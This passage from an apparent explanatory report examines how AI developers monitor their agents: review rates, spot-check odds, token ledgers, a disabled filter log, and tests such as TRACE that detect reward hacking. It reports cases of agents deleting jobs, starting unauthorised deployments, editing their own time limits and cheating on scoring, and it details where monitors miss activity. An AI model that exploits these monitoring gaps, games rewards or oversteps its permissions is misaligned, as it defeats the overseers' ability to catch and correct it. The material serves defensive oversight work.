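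By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of agent runs, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. Moderate alerts averaged about 46 a week over the five months, few enough for a small team to read carefully. But the count depends on where OpenAI set the threshold as well as on what the agents did, so a low count could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor rarely flags anything.

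As one check on this, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and had also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what an attentive employee would catch, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had flagged all 30, its true miss rate for such cases could still be almost 10%, because a monitor with that miss rate would flag all 30 about one time in 20.

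The comparison can't test the monitor on behaviour that employees don't notice. They report an agent that deletes a folder or ignores an instruction, but they have no reason to report one that quietly stops looking for better solutions. A developer could measure how often the monitor misses such behaviour by adding known examples to the logs and counting how many it flags.

The 99.9% figure is for coding traffic, so it probably didn't include training and evaluation runs. The agents that built a message board at OpenAI two months later were in runs of that kind. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which outsiders examined what share of OpenAI's agent activity the company monitors.

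### Anthropic's range of review rates

In the passages Zvi quotes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, review rates range from 100% for some agent traffic to a small fraction of a percent elsewhere. The report doesn't give a single overall figure. A second stage of review filters out common false alarms and summarises the most worrying actions that remain. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week and escalate some of them.

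The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185. If most of the 50 runs that people read each week are false alarms, then without this filter they would face more than 9,000, too many to read. But the filter also discards some genuine cases. Zvi thinks this is probably fine if the losses are close to random, because a behaviour that recurs would still reach someone eventually. If the filter consistently discards the same kind of case, people may never see those cases.

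Anthropic's 50 runs a week are close to OpenAI's 46 alerts, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's staff may also read less severe cases, and Anthropic's researchers choose from a different mix of activity. Still, staff at both companies seem to have little time for review. If either company doubled the amount its monitor read without adding staff, people would see a smaller share of what it flagged.

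Anthropic has been extending its monitoring coverage during 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed errors in the company's monitoring and other processes, and concluded that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that its offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which is roughly what happened before a subagent deleted jobs from its cluster.

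In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic also aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, with central records of all its critical AI development activities. AI would analyse the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. Zvi thinks Anthropic is not close to this and that it wouldn't be enough anyway. Limiting the records to "critical" activities could also leave gaps, because someone has to decide in advance which activities count. Few people would have put a store of software packages high on such a list before OpenAI's agents started leaving messages in one.

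These figures all concern developers' own use of agents. Customers with zero data retention leave no lasting record to review, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* notes that offering these terms to everyone would make it much harder for the company to detect misuse. An automatic classifier can still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but if it misses something, nobody can recheck the text later with a better one.

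### What spot checks can catch

A low review rate can still be useful, because misbehaviour that takes many steps gives a monitor many chances to see it. Let p be the review rate, meaning the probability that the monitor reads any given step, and let k be the number of steps that would reveal the problem. The monitor skips one step with probability 1 − p. If it chooses each step independently, it skips all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it reads at least one is therefore:

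1 − (1 − p)^k

| Review rate | 1 relevant step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |

At low review rates, the number of relevant steps needed for a 95% chance of reviewing at least one is about 3 divided by the rate. Spot checks therefore work best on long projects. A group of unauthorised agents that runs for several days might take thousands of relevant steps, and a 1% review rate would almost certainly catch at least one. If an agent skips two tests and writes "all tests pass", only one or two steps might reveal the problem, and a 1% rate would probably miss them.

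Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the monitor picks 1% of runs and reads each one in full. If all 300 relevant steps are in the same run, the chance of reading any of them is 1%, not 95%. The monitor reads just as many steps on average, but it reads either all 300 relevant steps or none of them. If the steps all belong to a type of activity that nobody reviews, the chance is zero however many there are. An agent that behaved differently where it expected review would also violate the assumption.

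Zvi suggests giving every output a small chance of random review, however harmless it seems. This would help with the second problem, since no activity would have a review rate of zero. Zvi also wants monitors to flag when they don't understand what an agent is doing or why, even if nothing looks wrong. That would create more work for reviewers, but it might catch problems that a list of known dangers would miss.

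The formula also gives only the chance that a monitor reads a relevant step, and the monitor may read one without recognising the problem. Suppose it recognises the problem in half of the relevant steps it reads, independently each time. With a 1% review rate and 300 relevant steps, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. But a monitor's mistakes may all have the same cause, as when one monitor accepted Mythos 5's belief that its targets were simulated. If the monitor has a 50% chance of misunderstanding the whole run in this way, and otherwise recognises the problem in every relevant step it reads, the chance of detection is 48%, and more steps can't raise it above 50%.

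Reviewers can misunderstand a long run if they read its steps separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. After seeing failures of this kind in an internal model, OpenAI paused access to it and built a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

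OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI already knew about these cases, so they provide less evidence about new kinds of failure.

A developer with a limited budget therefore faces a trade-off between checking scattered steps and reading whole runs. Scattered checks are more likely to cover some part of a long run, but the monitor may lack the context to interpret those steps. Reading whole runs provides that context but covers fewer runs. A developer could also combine the two, checking scattered steps and reading the entire run when a step looks odd.

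### When one setting disables a filter and its log

The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filter for contractors also switched off the filter's log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic had meant the setting only for internal use. For eleven months, the contractors' platforms produced no alerts, just as they would have if the filter had been working and no contractor had asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published while the filter was off, didn't consider the platforms as a source of risk.

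For its later review, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. Their most worrying finding was a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

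People therefore read 92 transcripts from about 133 million exchanges. The conclusion that nothing serious happened depends mostly on Sonnet 5, which had to recognise dangerous messages that staff would otherwise never see. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other, still unknown problems like this one had become more likely.

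To avoid this kind of failure, a developer needs a log that keeps running when the control is off. For example, the gateway that receives requests could count them, and the classifier could separately count the requests it checks. On the first day of Anthropic's failure, the gateway would have counted many requests from contractors and the classifier none, so a reviewer could have seen that something was wrong without reading any conversations.

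A developer can also send a harmless test message that the filter should block, then confirm that the log contains it. The test needs to be run on every platform, because a filter that works in the main product may be off somewhere else. The developer should also record changes to the setting in a log that the setting can't disable.

Anthropic already has another possible source of independent records. It now signs all of its internal token traffic so that it can verify which set of model weights produced an output. The signing is meant to detect tampering with models, but if it runs separately from the safety filters, the company could also use it to check whether its logs are complete.

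### What human reviewers can manage

A correct flag is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. Passi and Singh, in their study for the research institute Data & Society, say reviewers need to understand what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button alone meets none of these needs, because the reviewer still has to know when to press it.

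In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers give agents such as Claude Code and Codex repeatable tasks, like running an analysis or drawing a plot, and examine the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. On closer review, some results that looked complete turned out to depend on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

These reviewers have unusual advantages. They designed the tasks, they know which methods are acceptable, and their job is to check agents. A manager who receives an agent's market analysis may have none of these advantages and could miss a plausible shortcut even with the complete log.

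Passi and Singh also describe an early test of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code, although it was supposed to shorten the experiment. A reviewer who saw only the experiment's result might not realise that the system had tried to change the limit.

More reliable agents may be harder to review, because people become complacent when an agent is nearly always right and find it harder to notice its mistakes. People who read alerts could also become complacent. After 49 false alarms in a week, they may give the fiftieth alert too little attention.

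Anthropic has reported a failure at this final stage. Its automated monitors flagged defective training environments, such as ones that let a model earn reward by cheating, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

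Reviewers also have limited time. If an agent run takes an hour to understand, reviewing 50 runs a week is more than a full-time job for one person. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise for it. Otherwise, a reviewer may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

### Access for outside reviewers

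A developer that publishes its own coverage figures chooses what to count, and outsiders can't check those figures by testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover all deployments. Apollo, which evaluates AI models and wants to do embedded evaluations, says evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo notes that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

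In its pilot assessment, METR received access to raw reasoning at four companies and non-public information about how each company monitored its agents. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments in February and March 2026, but not to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. An outsider could hardly have reached this conclusion from public documents alone.

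The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

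Since October, a METR team has had deeper access at Anthropic, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this access and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six people, with workspace and equipment at the company. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

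OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

An assessor who sees only the records a company selects can judge whether the monitor handled those records well. But to find activity that never reached the monitor, the assessor needs to compare the monitor's logs with other records, such as lists of running jobs or API keys, and question the engineers who maintain those records.

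### Logging duties in the EU

These outside assessments are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

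Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Claude Code normally keeps session data on a user's machine for 30 days. A company that used it to help screen job applicants would need to change that setting or store the records elsewhere to meet the six-month requirement. An agent that only speeds up billing software would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

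The logging duty is also fairly general. It requires a system to record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it doesn't mention reasoning traces, subagents or model calls made inside tools. A company could probably comply with logs that leave out much of an agent's computation.

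## Token counts as a warning signal

Providers charge by the token, so a model call made on the deployer's account adds to the bill even if the harness never logged it. A deployer can check for missing calls by comparing the bill with the execution log. Deployers can also use token counts to find recorded runs of unusual size, such as a ten-minute job that used as many tokens as a normal week's work. In that case the log is complete, and the count only gives someone a reason to read it.

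### A ledger of tokens

Suppose a company's coding agents all use one account, and the provider bills it for 1,000,000 tokens on Tuesday. The company adds up the tokens in every call it has a record of and subtracts the sum from the bill:

| Entry | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Provider's bill | 1,000,000 |
| Main loop | −420,000 |
| Subagents | −360,000 |
| Upkeep calls | −170,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 50,000 |

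The remainder is 5% of the bill. It might come from a program that an agent wrote and ran with the harness's API key. If each call used 850 tokens, as in the earlier customer complaints example, 50,000 tokens would be about 59 calls.

The remainder is only as accurate as the other entries. One of the main usage fields in Anthropic's agent software leaves out subagents, so a company that relied on it would find 410,000 tokens unexplained. A company that forgot to count the upkeep calls, such as those for status lines, would find 220,000 unexplained.

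Errors can also cancel out. If the log counts 50,000 subagent tokens twice and misses 50,000 tokens from a program, the remainder is zero and the company notices nothing. Keeping separate ledgers for input and output, for each model and for each hour makes this much less likely, because the errors would have to cancel in every ledger.

### The records a ledger needs

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a report that totals tokens by minute, hour or day. The report separates uncached input, cached input, input written to the cache, and output, and the customer can filter it by API key, workspace or model. OpenAI has a similar report that also gives the number of model requests.

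Request counts help distinguish missing calls from counting errors. If OpenAI counted 459 requests and the harness logged 400, then 59 calls are missing from the log, regardless of any confusion in the token figures. If the requests match but the tokens don't, the company probably has a counting error.

These reports give totals for a period, so they can't identify the missing call, but minute-by-minute figures can narrow the search. If the whole remainder falls between 14:02 and 14:12, the company can check which programs its agents were running then.

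OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard names for usage data, includes the fields that matter on the deployer's side. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to their own repository.

| Field (each name starts with "gen_ai.") | Use in the ledger |
|---|---|
| usage.input_tokens | All input, including cached input |
| usage.cache_read.input_tokens and usage.cache_creation.input_tokens | The parts of the input that the provider read from its cache or wrote to it |
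| usage.output_tokens | All output, including reasoning |
| usage.reasoning.output_tokens | The reasoning part of the output |
| response.id | Identifies one output, so the deployer can remove duplicates |
| agent.id and conversation.id | Assign the call to an agent and a session |
| operation.name | Separates model calls from tool runs and from records of a whole agent run |
| provider.name and response.model | Match the call to the right bill |

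The cache and reasoning fields are already included in the totals above them, so adding all five usage fields would count some tokens twice. The same could happen if a harness reports tokens for each call and again for the whole agent run, so the operation name is needed to tell these records apart.

A call can also appear in a trace without adding to the token total. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* forbids software from reporting token usage if it can't get a count efficiently and the user hasn't turned on offline counting. The deployer should treat a missing count as unknown, not as zero.

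Claude Code's traces make the ledger's subagent entry fairly easy to fill in, because they nest each subagent's model calls under the tool call that started the subagent. But tracing is still in beta and field names may change between releases, so a ledger that searches for an old name could miss a whole category of calls after an update.

### Innocent causes of a remainder

Most remainders probably have dull explanations, and the company should rule these out before it suspects an agent.

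Retries are one reason a provider may bill for more tokens than the harness logs. If a connection drops halfway through an output, the harness may resend the request and log only the second attempt, while the provider bills for both. In *Token Budgets*, a catalogue of agents that overspent, Khan (2026) notes that a cancelled output may arrive without its final usage figures, so the harness has no count to log.

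Cached input causes confusion because OpenAI includes it in its input total, whereas Anthropic lists it separately. An example record in Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* has 1,500 tokens written to the cache and 200 read from it. A company that compared only the uncached figure with OpenTelemetry's input total would find a discrepancy of 1,700 tokens. Records from a single provider can also be inconsistent. In the forum thread *Dashboard usage vs Prompt response usage not matching*, an OpenAI customer says the usage report showed zero cached tokens for a day when individual responses had shown some.

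If the company estimates token counts itself, its estimates can be wrong because tokenizers differ. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and each model family has its own. Khan tested an estimate based on text length and found that it could be too low by a factor of 1.88 for Anthropic's models, with the worst case in complicated tool descriptions. A provider can also change its tokenizer, which would make estimates based on the old one wrong.

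Billing can also lag. A call that starts at 23:59 on Monday and ends at 00:02 on Tuesday may appear in Monday's log but on Tuesday's bill. If such calls explain Tuesday's extra 50,000 tokens, Monday's bill should be about 50,000 tokens lower than Monday's log. The company can check this by rerunning the ledger over both days.

Finally, the export may have failed. Anthropic suggests checking for a session count that Claude Code emits whenever a session starts. If 30 people used Claude Code and the records contain 20 sessions, the problem is in the telemetry.

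A company could run known jobs on a separate key for a week to learn what a normal remainder looks like. It could also deliberately make a few calls outside the harness and check that they show up in the ledger. Even a good ledger covers only accounts the company pays for, so it leaves out models running on the company's own machines and calls that a tool server makes with its own key. The company also has to trust the provider's counts.

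### How much ordinary runs vary

To find recorded runs that used unusually many or few tokens, a deployer needs a baseline, which is the normal range of token use for a given task. This is difficult because agents use very different numbers of tokens on the same task.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and found a typical ratio of about 2.5 between the highest and lowest runs, with roughly 72% of the groups of runs above 2. According to the paper, a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated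 48 tasks, so newer models haven't eliminated this variation.

Suppose an agent normally uses 2 million tokens to update a software library. A hidden side job of 200,000 tokens would add 10%, and nobody could tell that increase from the extra tokens the agent uses when an update goes badly.

A person's sense of how hard a task is doesn't help much in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer. Of the problems expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. Token use also depends on the model. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A baseline therefore has to be specific to the task, the model and probably the version of the harness.

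Wording also affects token spending. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cutting a full task specification down to a plain description raised spending by 29.7%. It also found that a single trial run costing eleven cents gave a baseline that predicted spending on a new task to within about 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement. An alert at three or four times the predicted cost would therefore be realistic, but one at 20% above it would go off too often.

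An agent's own prediction of its token use is a poor baseline. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their use before starting a task, the predictions had a weak to moderate correlation with actual use (at most 0.39), and every model guessed too low. *TokenCast* forecasts use during a run. Its ranges were wider than the models' own but scored better because the actual totals fell less far outside them.

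### Loops, budgets and growth alerts

Looping agents are the easiest for a token alert to catch, because their token use keeps rising. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, using public reports on 21 software frameworks. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The catalogue doesn't measure how common overruns are, since Khan searched for them specifically.

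Bai and colleagues offer a way to tell whether an agent is stuck in a loop or working on a hard problem. On the same task, the runs that used the most tokens repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and they were no more accurate than runs that used a moderate number. An agent that has used four times its usual tokens is probably stuck if it has opened one file 60 times, but if it has opened 60 different files, the task may be larger than expected.

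A budget turns the baseline into a limit. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps a central ledger. Before each call, the gateway calculates the most tokens the call could use and reserves that many from the agent's account, then afterward returns any that weren't used. An agent with too few tokens left can't make the call. The ledger doesn't cover tools that use no tokens, so the gateway limits their number, running time and output size separately.

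Subagents can overspend a simpler budget. If $10 remains and a lead agent starts five subagents at once, each may check the balance, see $10 and spend it, for a total of $50. Khan found this fault in 11 of the catalogued cases. In a test, spending went over the limit in all 30 runs when several subagents could update a shared counter at once, but never when only one could update it at a time.

A cap stops an agent only after it has spent the money. Growth alerts are meant to go off earlier, by tracking how fast the prompt gets longer. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose outside tools had been compromised and returned inflated results, which the customer then paid to reprocess with every later call. Its standard alert goes off if the prompt grows between two calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the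 length of the first prompt.

The alert went off in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. On the recorded attacks, a slightly adjusted version acted after an average of 2.33 turns, when 5.1% of the unwanted spending had gone through. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens had no false alarms but took 4.67 turns and let 26.1% through. Slow growth doesn't trigger the alert, so the researchers combine it with caps on total tokens, tool calls and cost.

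These caps also stopped legitimate work. A limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, a fixed budget of $0.10 stopped 9 of 24 legitimate jobs, each after it had passed nine of its ten milestones. The thresholds would need adjusting for coding agents, which can add 10,000 tokens to a prompt by opening one long file.

### Reasoning effort

An agent that cheats on a task may use fewer tokens than an honest one, or the same number. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a fault in the scoring instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. If the model still writes a long, plausible solution, neither its token count nor its reasoning looks unusual.

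Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how much of that reasoning the model needed. They assume that a model takes a shortcut because it is easier than the task, so a cheating model should be able to pass long before it reaches the end of its written reasoning. Their test, called TRACE, works as follows:

1. The model solves a problem, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
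2. The tester cuts the reasoning off at several points, for instance after 10%, 20% and 30%.
3. At each cut, the tester inserts markers that end the reasoning and make the model answer at once.
4. The tester scores the answers with the same checker that the training used, faults included. For mathematics, the researchers take five answers at each cut and average the scores.
5. The tester plots the average score against the share of reasoning kept, and measures the area under the curve.

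If r(f) is the expected score when the model keeps a fraction f of its reasoning, the TRACE score is the integral of r(f) from f = 0 to f = 1. A model that always fails with less than 80% of its reasoning and always passes after that scores 0.2, while one that switches at 10% scores 0.9. The researchers flag anything above the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning as cheating.

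One of their problems asks how many irregular triangles one can form from the corners of a cube. The number 24 appears before the question, as a problem number would, and is also the answer. The model's reasoning first reaches a different number, then appears to correct itself to 24. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model could already answer 24.

The researchers built two types of loophole. In the first, the prompt contained the answer. The mathematics tasks disguised it as a problem number, and the coding tasks gave it openly with an instruction not to use it. In the second, a faulty checker accepted any negative number, or any program containing the word "else". The researchers trained models on these tasks until the models scored higher than those trained without a loophole. They then supplied a wrong hint or used a correct checker, and counted an answer as cheating if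 it now failed.

For comparison, a larger model acted as a monitor, reading the full reasoning and judging whether it was genuine. The researchers scored both methods by F1, a 0-to-1 measure that is high only if a test catches most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. TRACE improved on the 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in coding. In one setting, where a single model had a loophole on some problems but not others, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the monitor. On code, TRACE held at 0.6 while the monitor stayed below 0.1.

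The length of the reasoning changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was cheating, so someone with only the reasoning token count would have seen no difference.

TRACE has clear limits. If a model can guess the answer, as with multiple-choice questions, it may pass early without using a loophole. A model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem also gets a high score. If the original model already cheats, the threshold starts too high. One small model stopped writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut. When the researchers made a hint harder to use, by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to work it out in writing, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch it. Each method can therefore catch some cheating that the other misses.

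### Later tests of the measure

Other researchers have since tested TRACE against new methods, with mixed results. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) focused on the stage of training when cheating is just emerging. TRACE reached an F1 of about 0.6 on code and logic puzzles, and at most 0.53 early in mathematics training. The monitor that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on code. The paper's own method scored about 0.8 on both logic and code. It calculates how training on each answer would change the model's weights, groups answers with similar effects, and has a reviewer label 16 examples from each group.

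Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the monitor. Their method also forces an early answer, but it checks how sure the model is of the first token instead of sampling and scoring whole answers. The ranges below cover three kinds of shortcut:

| Method | F1, mathematics | F1, code | Seconds per problem |
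|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the reasoning | 0.59–0.66 | 0.22–0.63 | 0.2 |
| TRACE | 0.66–0.94 | 0.60–0.74 | About 4 |
| Early confidence | 0.73–0.95 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.2–0.4 |

TRACE did much better here in mathematics than in the tests on early training. Two likely reasons are that these models had already learned to cheat thoroughly and that the researchers set TRACE's threshold using labelled examples. On coding tasks whose prompts openly stated the answer, TRACE was barely better than GPT-4o.

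Both TRACE and its training checker need a way to score answers, which many real tasks lack. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by comparing each early answer with the model's own final answer. They gave a small model 50 school mathematics problems, with and without the answer as a hint. The model typically settled on its final answer after 3% of its reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. Given a random hinted solution and a random unhinted one, this measure tells which is which about 88% of the time. Settling early doesn't prove that the model used the hint, and on easy problems the model settled early with or without it.

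Shen and colleagues cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and take five answers at each cut, so 600 tokens of reasoning need about 100 extra model calls. They consider this acceptable for an audit but too much computation for continuous monitoring.

All of these experiments used small models on short problems with planted shortcuts, and the monitors were far weaker than current ones. An agent that has been editing files for three hours would be harder to test, because the tester would have to restore the files to their state at each cut. The tester also needs the raw reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, which customers of the main closed models don't have. The provider could run the test or give an auditor the access to run it.

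### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs, of which 10 are bad, and a test that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad runs | 8 | 2 |
| 99,990 ordinary runs | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged runs are bad. A team that reads 50 runs a week, as Anthropic's researchers do, would need 20 weeks to read all the flagged ones.

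A baseline that flags the largest 1% of runs has this problem by design, since about 1% of ordinary runs will always be in that group. The growth alert's measured rate of 0.19% would give a much more manageable 190 or so false alarms per 100,000 runs. But the study's main set of harmless runs contained only 210. None of them set off the alert, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or about 1,400 false alarms.

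The F1 scores for reasoning effort can mislead in the same way. Suppose a test catches 90% of the cheating in a set where half the answers are cheating, and 90% of its flags are correct. Its F1 is 0.9, but it also flags 10% of the honest answers. On the company's 100,000 runs, it would find 9 bad runs and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

In training, by contrast, cheating can become very common. In the mathematics experiment by Wang, Pham and colleagues, the model cheated in more than 90% of its responses after about 20 steps. A developer can detect a loophole in a training environment by noticing that many scores have risen together, even if some individual answers are misjudged. Similarly, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a model to compare them. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole.

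For rare misbehaviour, a second test can make the alerts usable if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a monitor reads the roughly 1,000 flagged runs, keeps 6 of the 8 bad ones and dismisses 99% of the rest, people have 16 runs to read. Together, the two tests miss 4 of the original 10 bad runs, and the monitor needs the text of the runs as well as their token counts.

### Cheap acts and large totals

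A token count measures the amount of text, not its content. One call may summarise a bug report while another writes an email containing a customer's password, and both may have 12,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Their records in the ledger would differ only in the time and the identifiers.

Many harmful acts also use few tokens. A command that copies a customer database to an outside server might take 60 tokens to write, which is 0.006% of the 1,000,000 tokens the company used on Tuesday. A deployer who watches only for high totals would also miss an agent that holds back effort. Investigating low totals as well would mostly turn up easy tasks.

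Token counts work better against misbehaviour that needs a lot of model computation. If agents secretly started 20 others, and each of those made 40 calls of 20,000 tokens, the new agents would use 16 million tokens. That would be easy to notice on an account that normally uses 1 million a day. At a company that uses 10 billion a day, it would be only 0.16% of the total. If retries and caching errors left 5% of that company's tokens unexplained, the gap would be 500 million tokens, enough to hide 31 such groups.

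## Checking the token counts a provider reports

A customer can check the harness's log against the bill, but both usually rely on the provider's own token counts. If the two matched and the provider then added 20% to every count, they would still match. The customer can recount the tokens in the text they receive, but not in reasoning that the provider does not send.

### What the customer cannot verify

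Sun and colleagues set the problem out formally. Let T be the number of tokens a request really used and C the number of calls to models and tools. The provider reports T′ tokens and C′ calls, and charges a price p per token and c per call. The customer sees T′ and C′ but never T or C. If the provider overstates either figure, its extra income is:

(T′ − T)p + (C′ − C)c

Their full version also covers a provider that quietly runs a cheaper model than the one it charges for.

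A request that uses 12,500 reasoning tokens at $40 per million should cost $0.50. If the provider reports 15,000 tokens, the customer pays $0.60 for the same answer. For a larger job, Wang and colleagues cite a test run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They calculate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could add more than $12,000 to such a bill.

In token inflation, a provider can report tokens that the model never generated, or it can add filler to the reasoning, in which case the count is accurate but the customer pays for useless text. In call inflation, a provider can report calls that never happened, split a task into needlessly small pieces, or have its agents exchange wordy messages and use tools unnecessarily.

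### Whether any provider has done this

Sun and colleagues argue from incentives and don't accuse any company. The measurements so far come from third-party gateways and similar services, which sell access to other companies' models.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent the same questions to GPT-4o through ten gateways and through the official service. They calculated what each should have charged from its published prices and reported token counts. Eight gateways and the official service charged the calculated amount, while the other two gateways charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. An overcharge does not prove that a token count was false, and the method could miss a false count because it relies on the reported counts. One gateway reported about 365,000 output tokens for questions that took about 201,000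 on the official service, and its charge still matched the calculated amount. It may have been running a different model that writes longer answers.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether services deliberately lengthen their output. The researchers asked each service 20 questions twice, once as normal and once with an added prompt that makes a model write more. The prompt should have less effect on a service that is already lengthening its answers. Seven of 15 services showed this pattern. In tests on four open models, where the researchers knew whether answers were being lengthened, the false alarm rate averaged under 2%.

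Chen and colleagues don't consider the seven results conclusive, because they couldn't see how the services were set up. All seven services advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, and none of the four offering the older GPT-4o mini showed the pattern, so the newer models may just react differently to the added prompt. Running the test on OpenAI's own service would help show whether they do.

Neither study shows a provider reporting a false token count, and neither tested hidden reasoning, where a false count would be hardest to notice.

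### Committing to hidden reasoning with a hash tree

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that lets a provider keep its reasoning private. The audit relies on a hash tree. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

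Suppose a reasoning trace consists of four blocks, A, B, C and D:

1. The provider hashes each block to get h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D).
2. It joins h(A) and h(B) and hashes the result to get h(AB). It does the same with the other two to get h(CD).
3. It joins h(AB) and h(CD), hashes them to get a single string called the root, and sends the root to the auditor.
4. The auditor asks for block C. The provider sends C, h(D) and h(AB).
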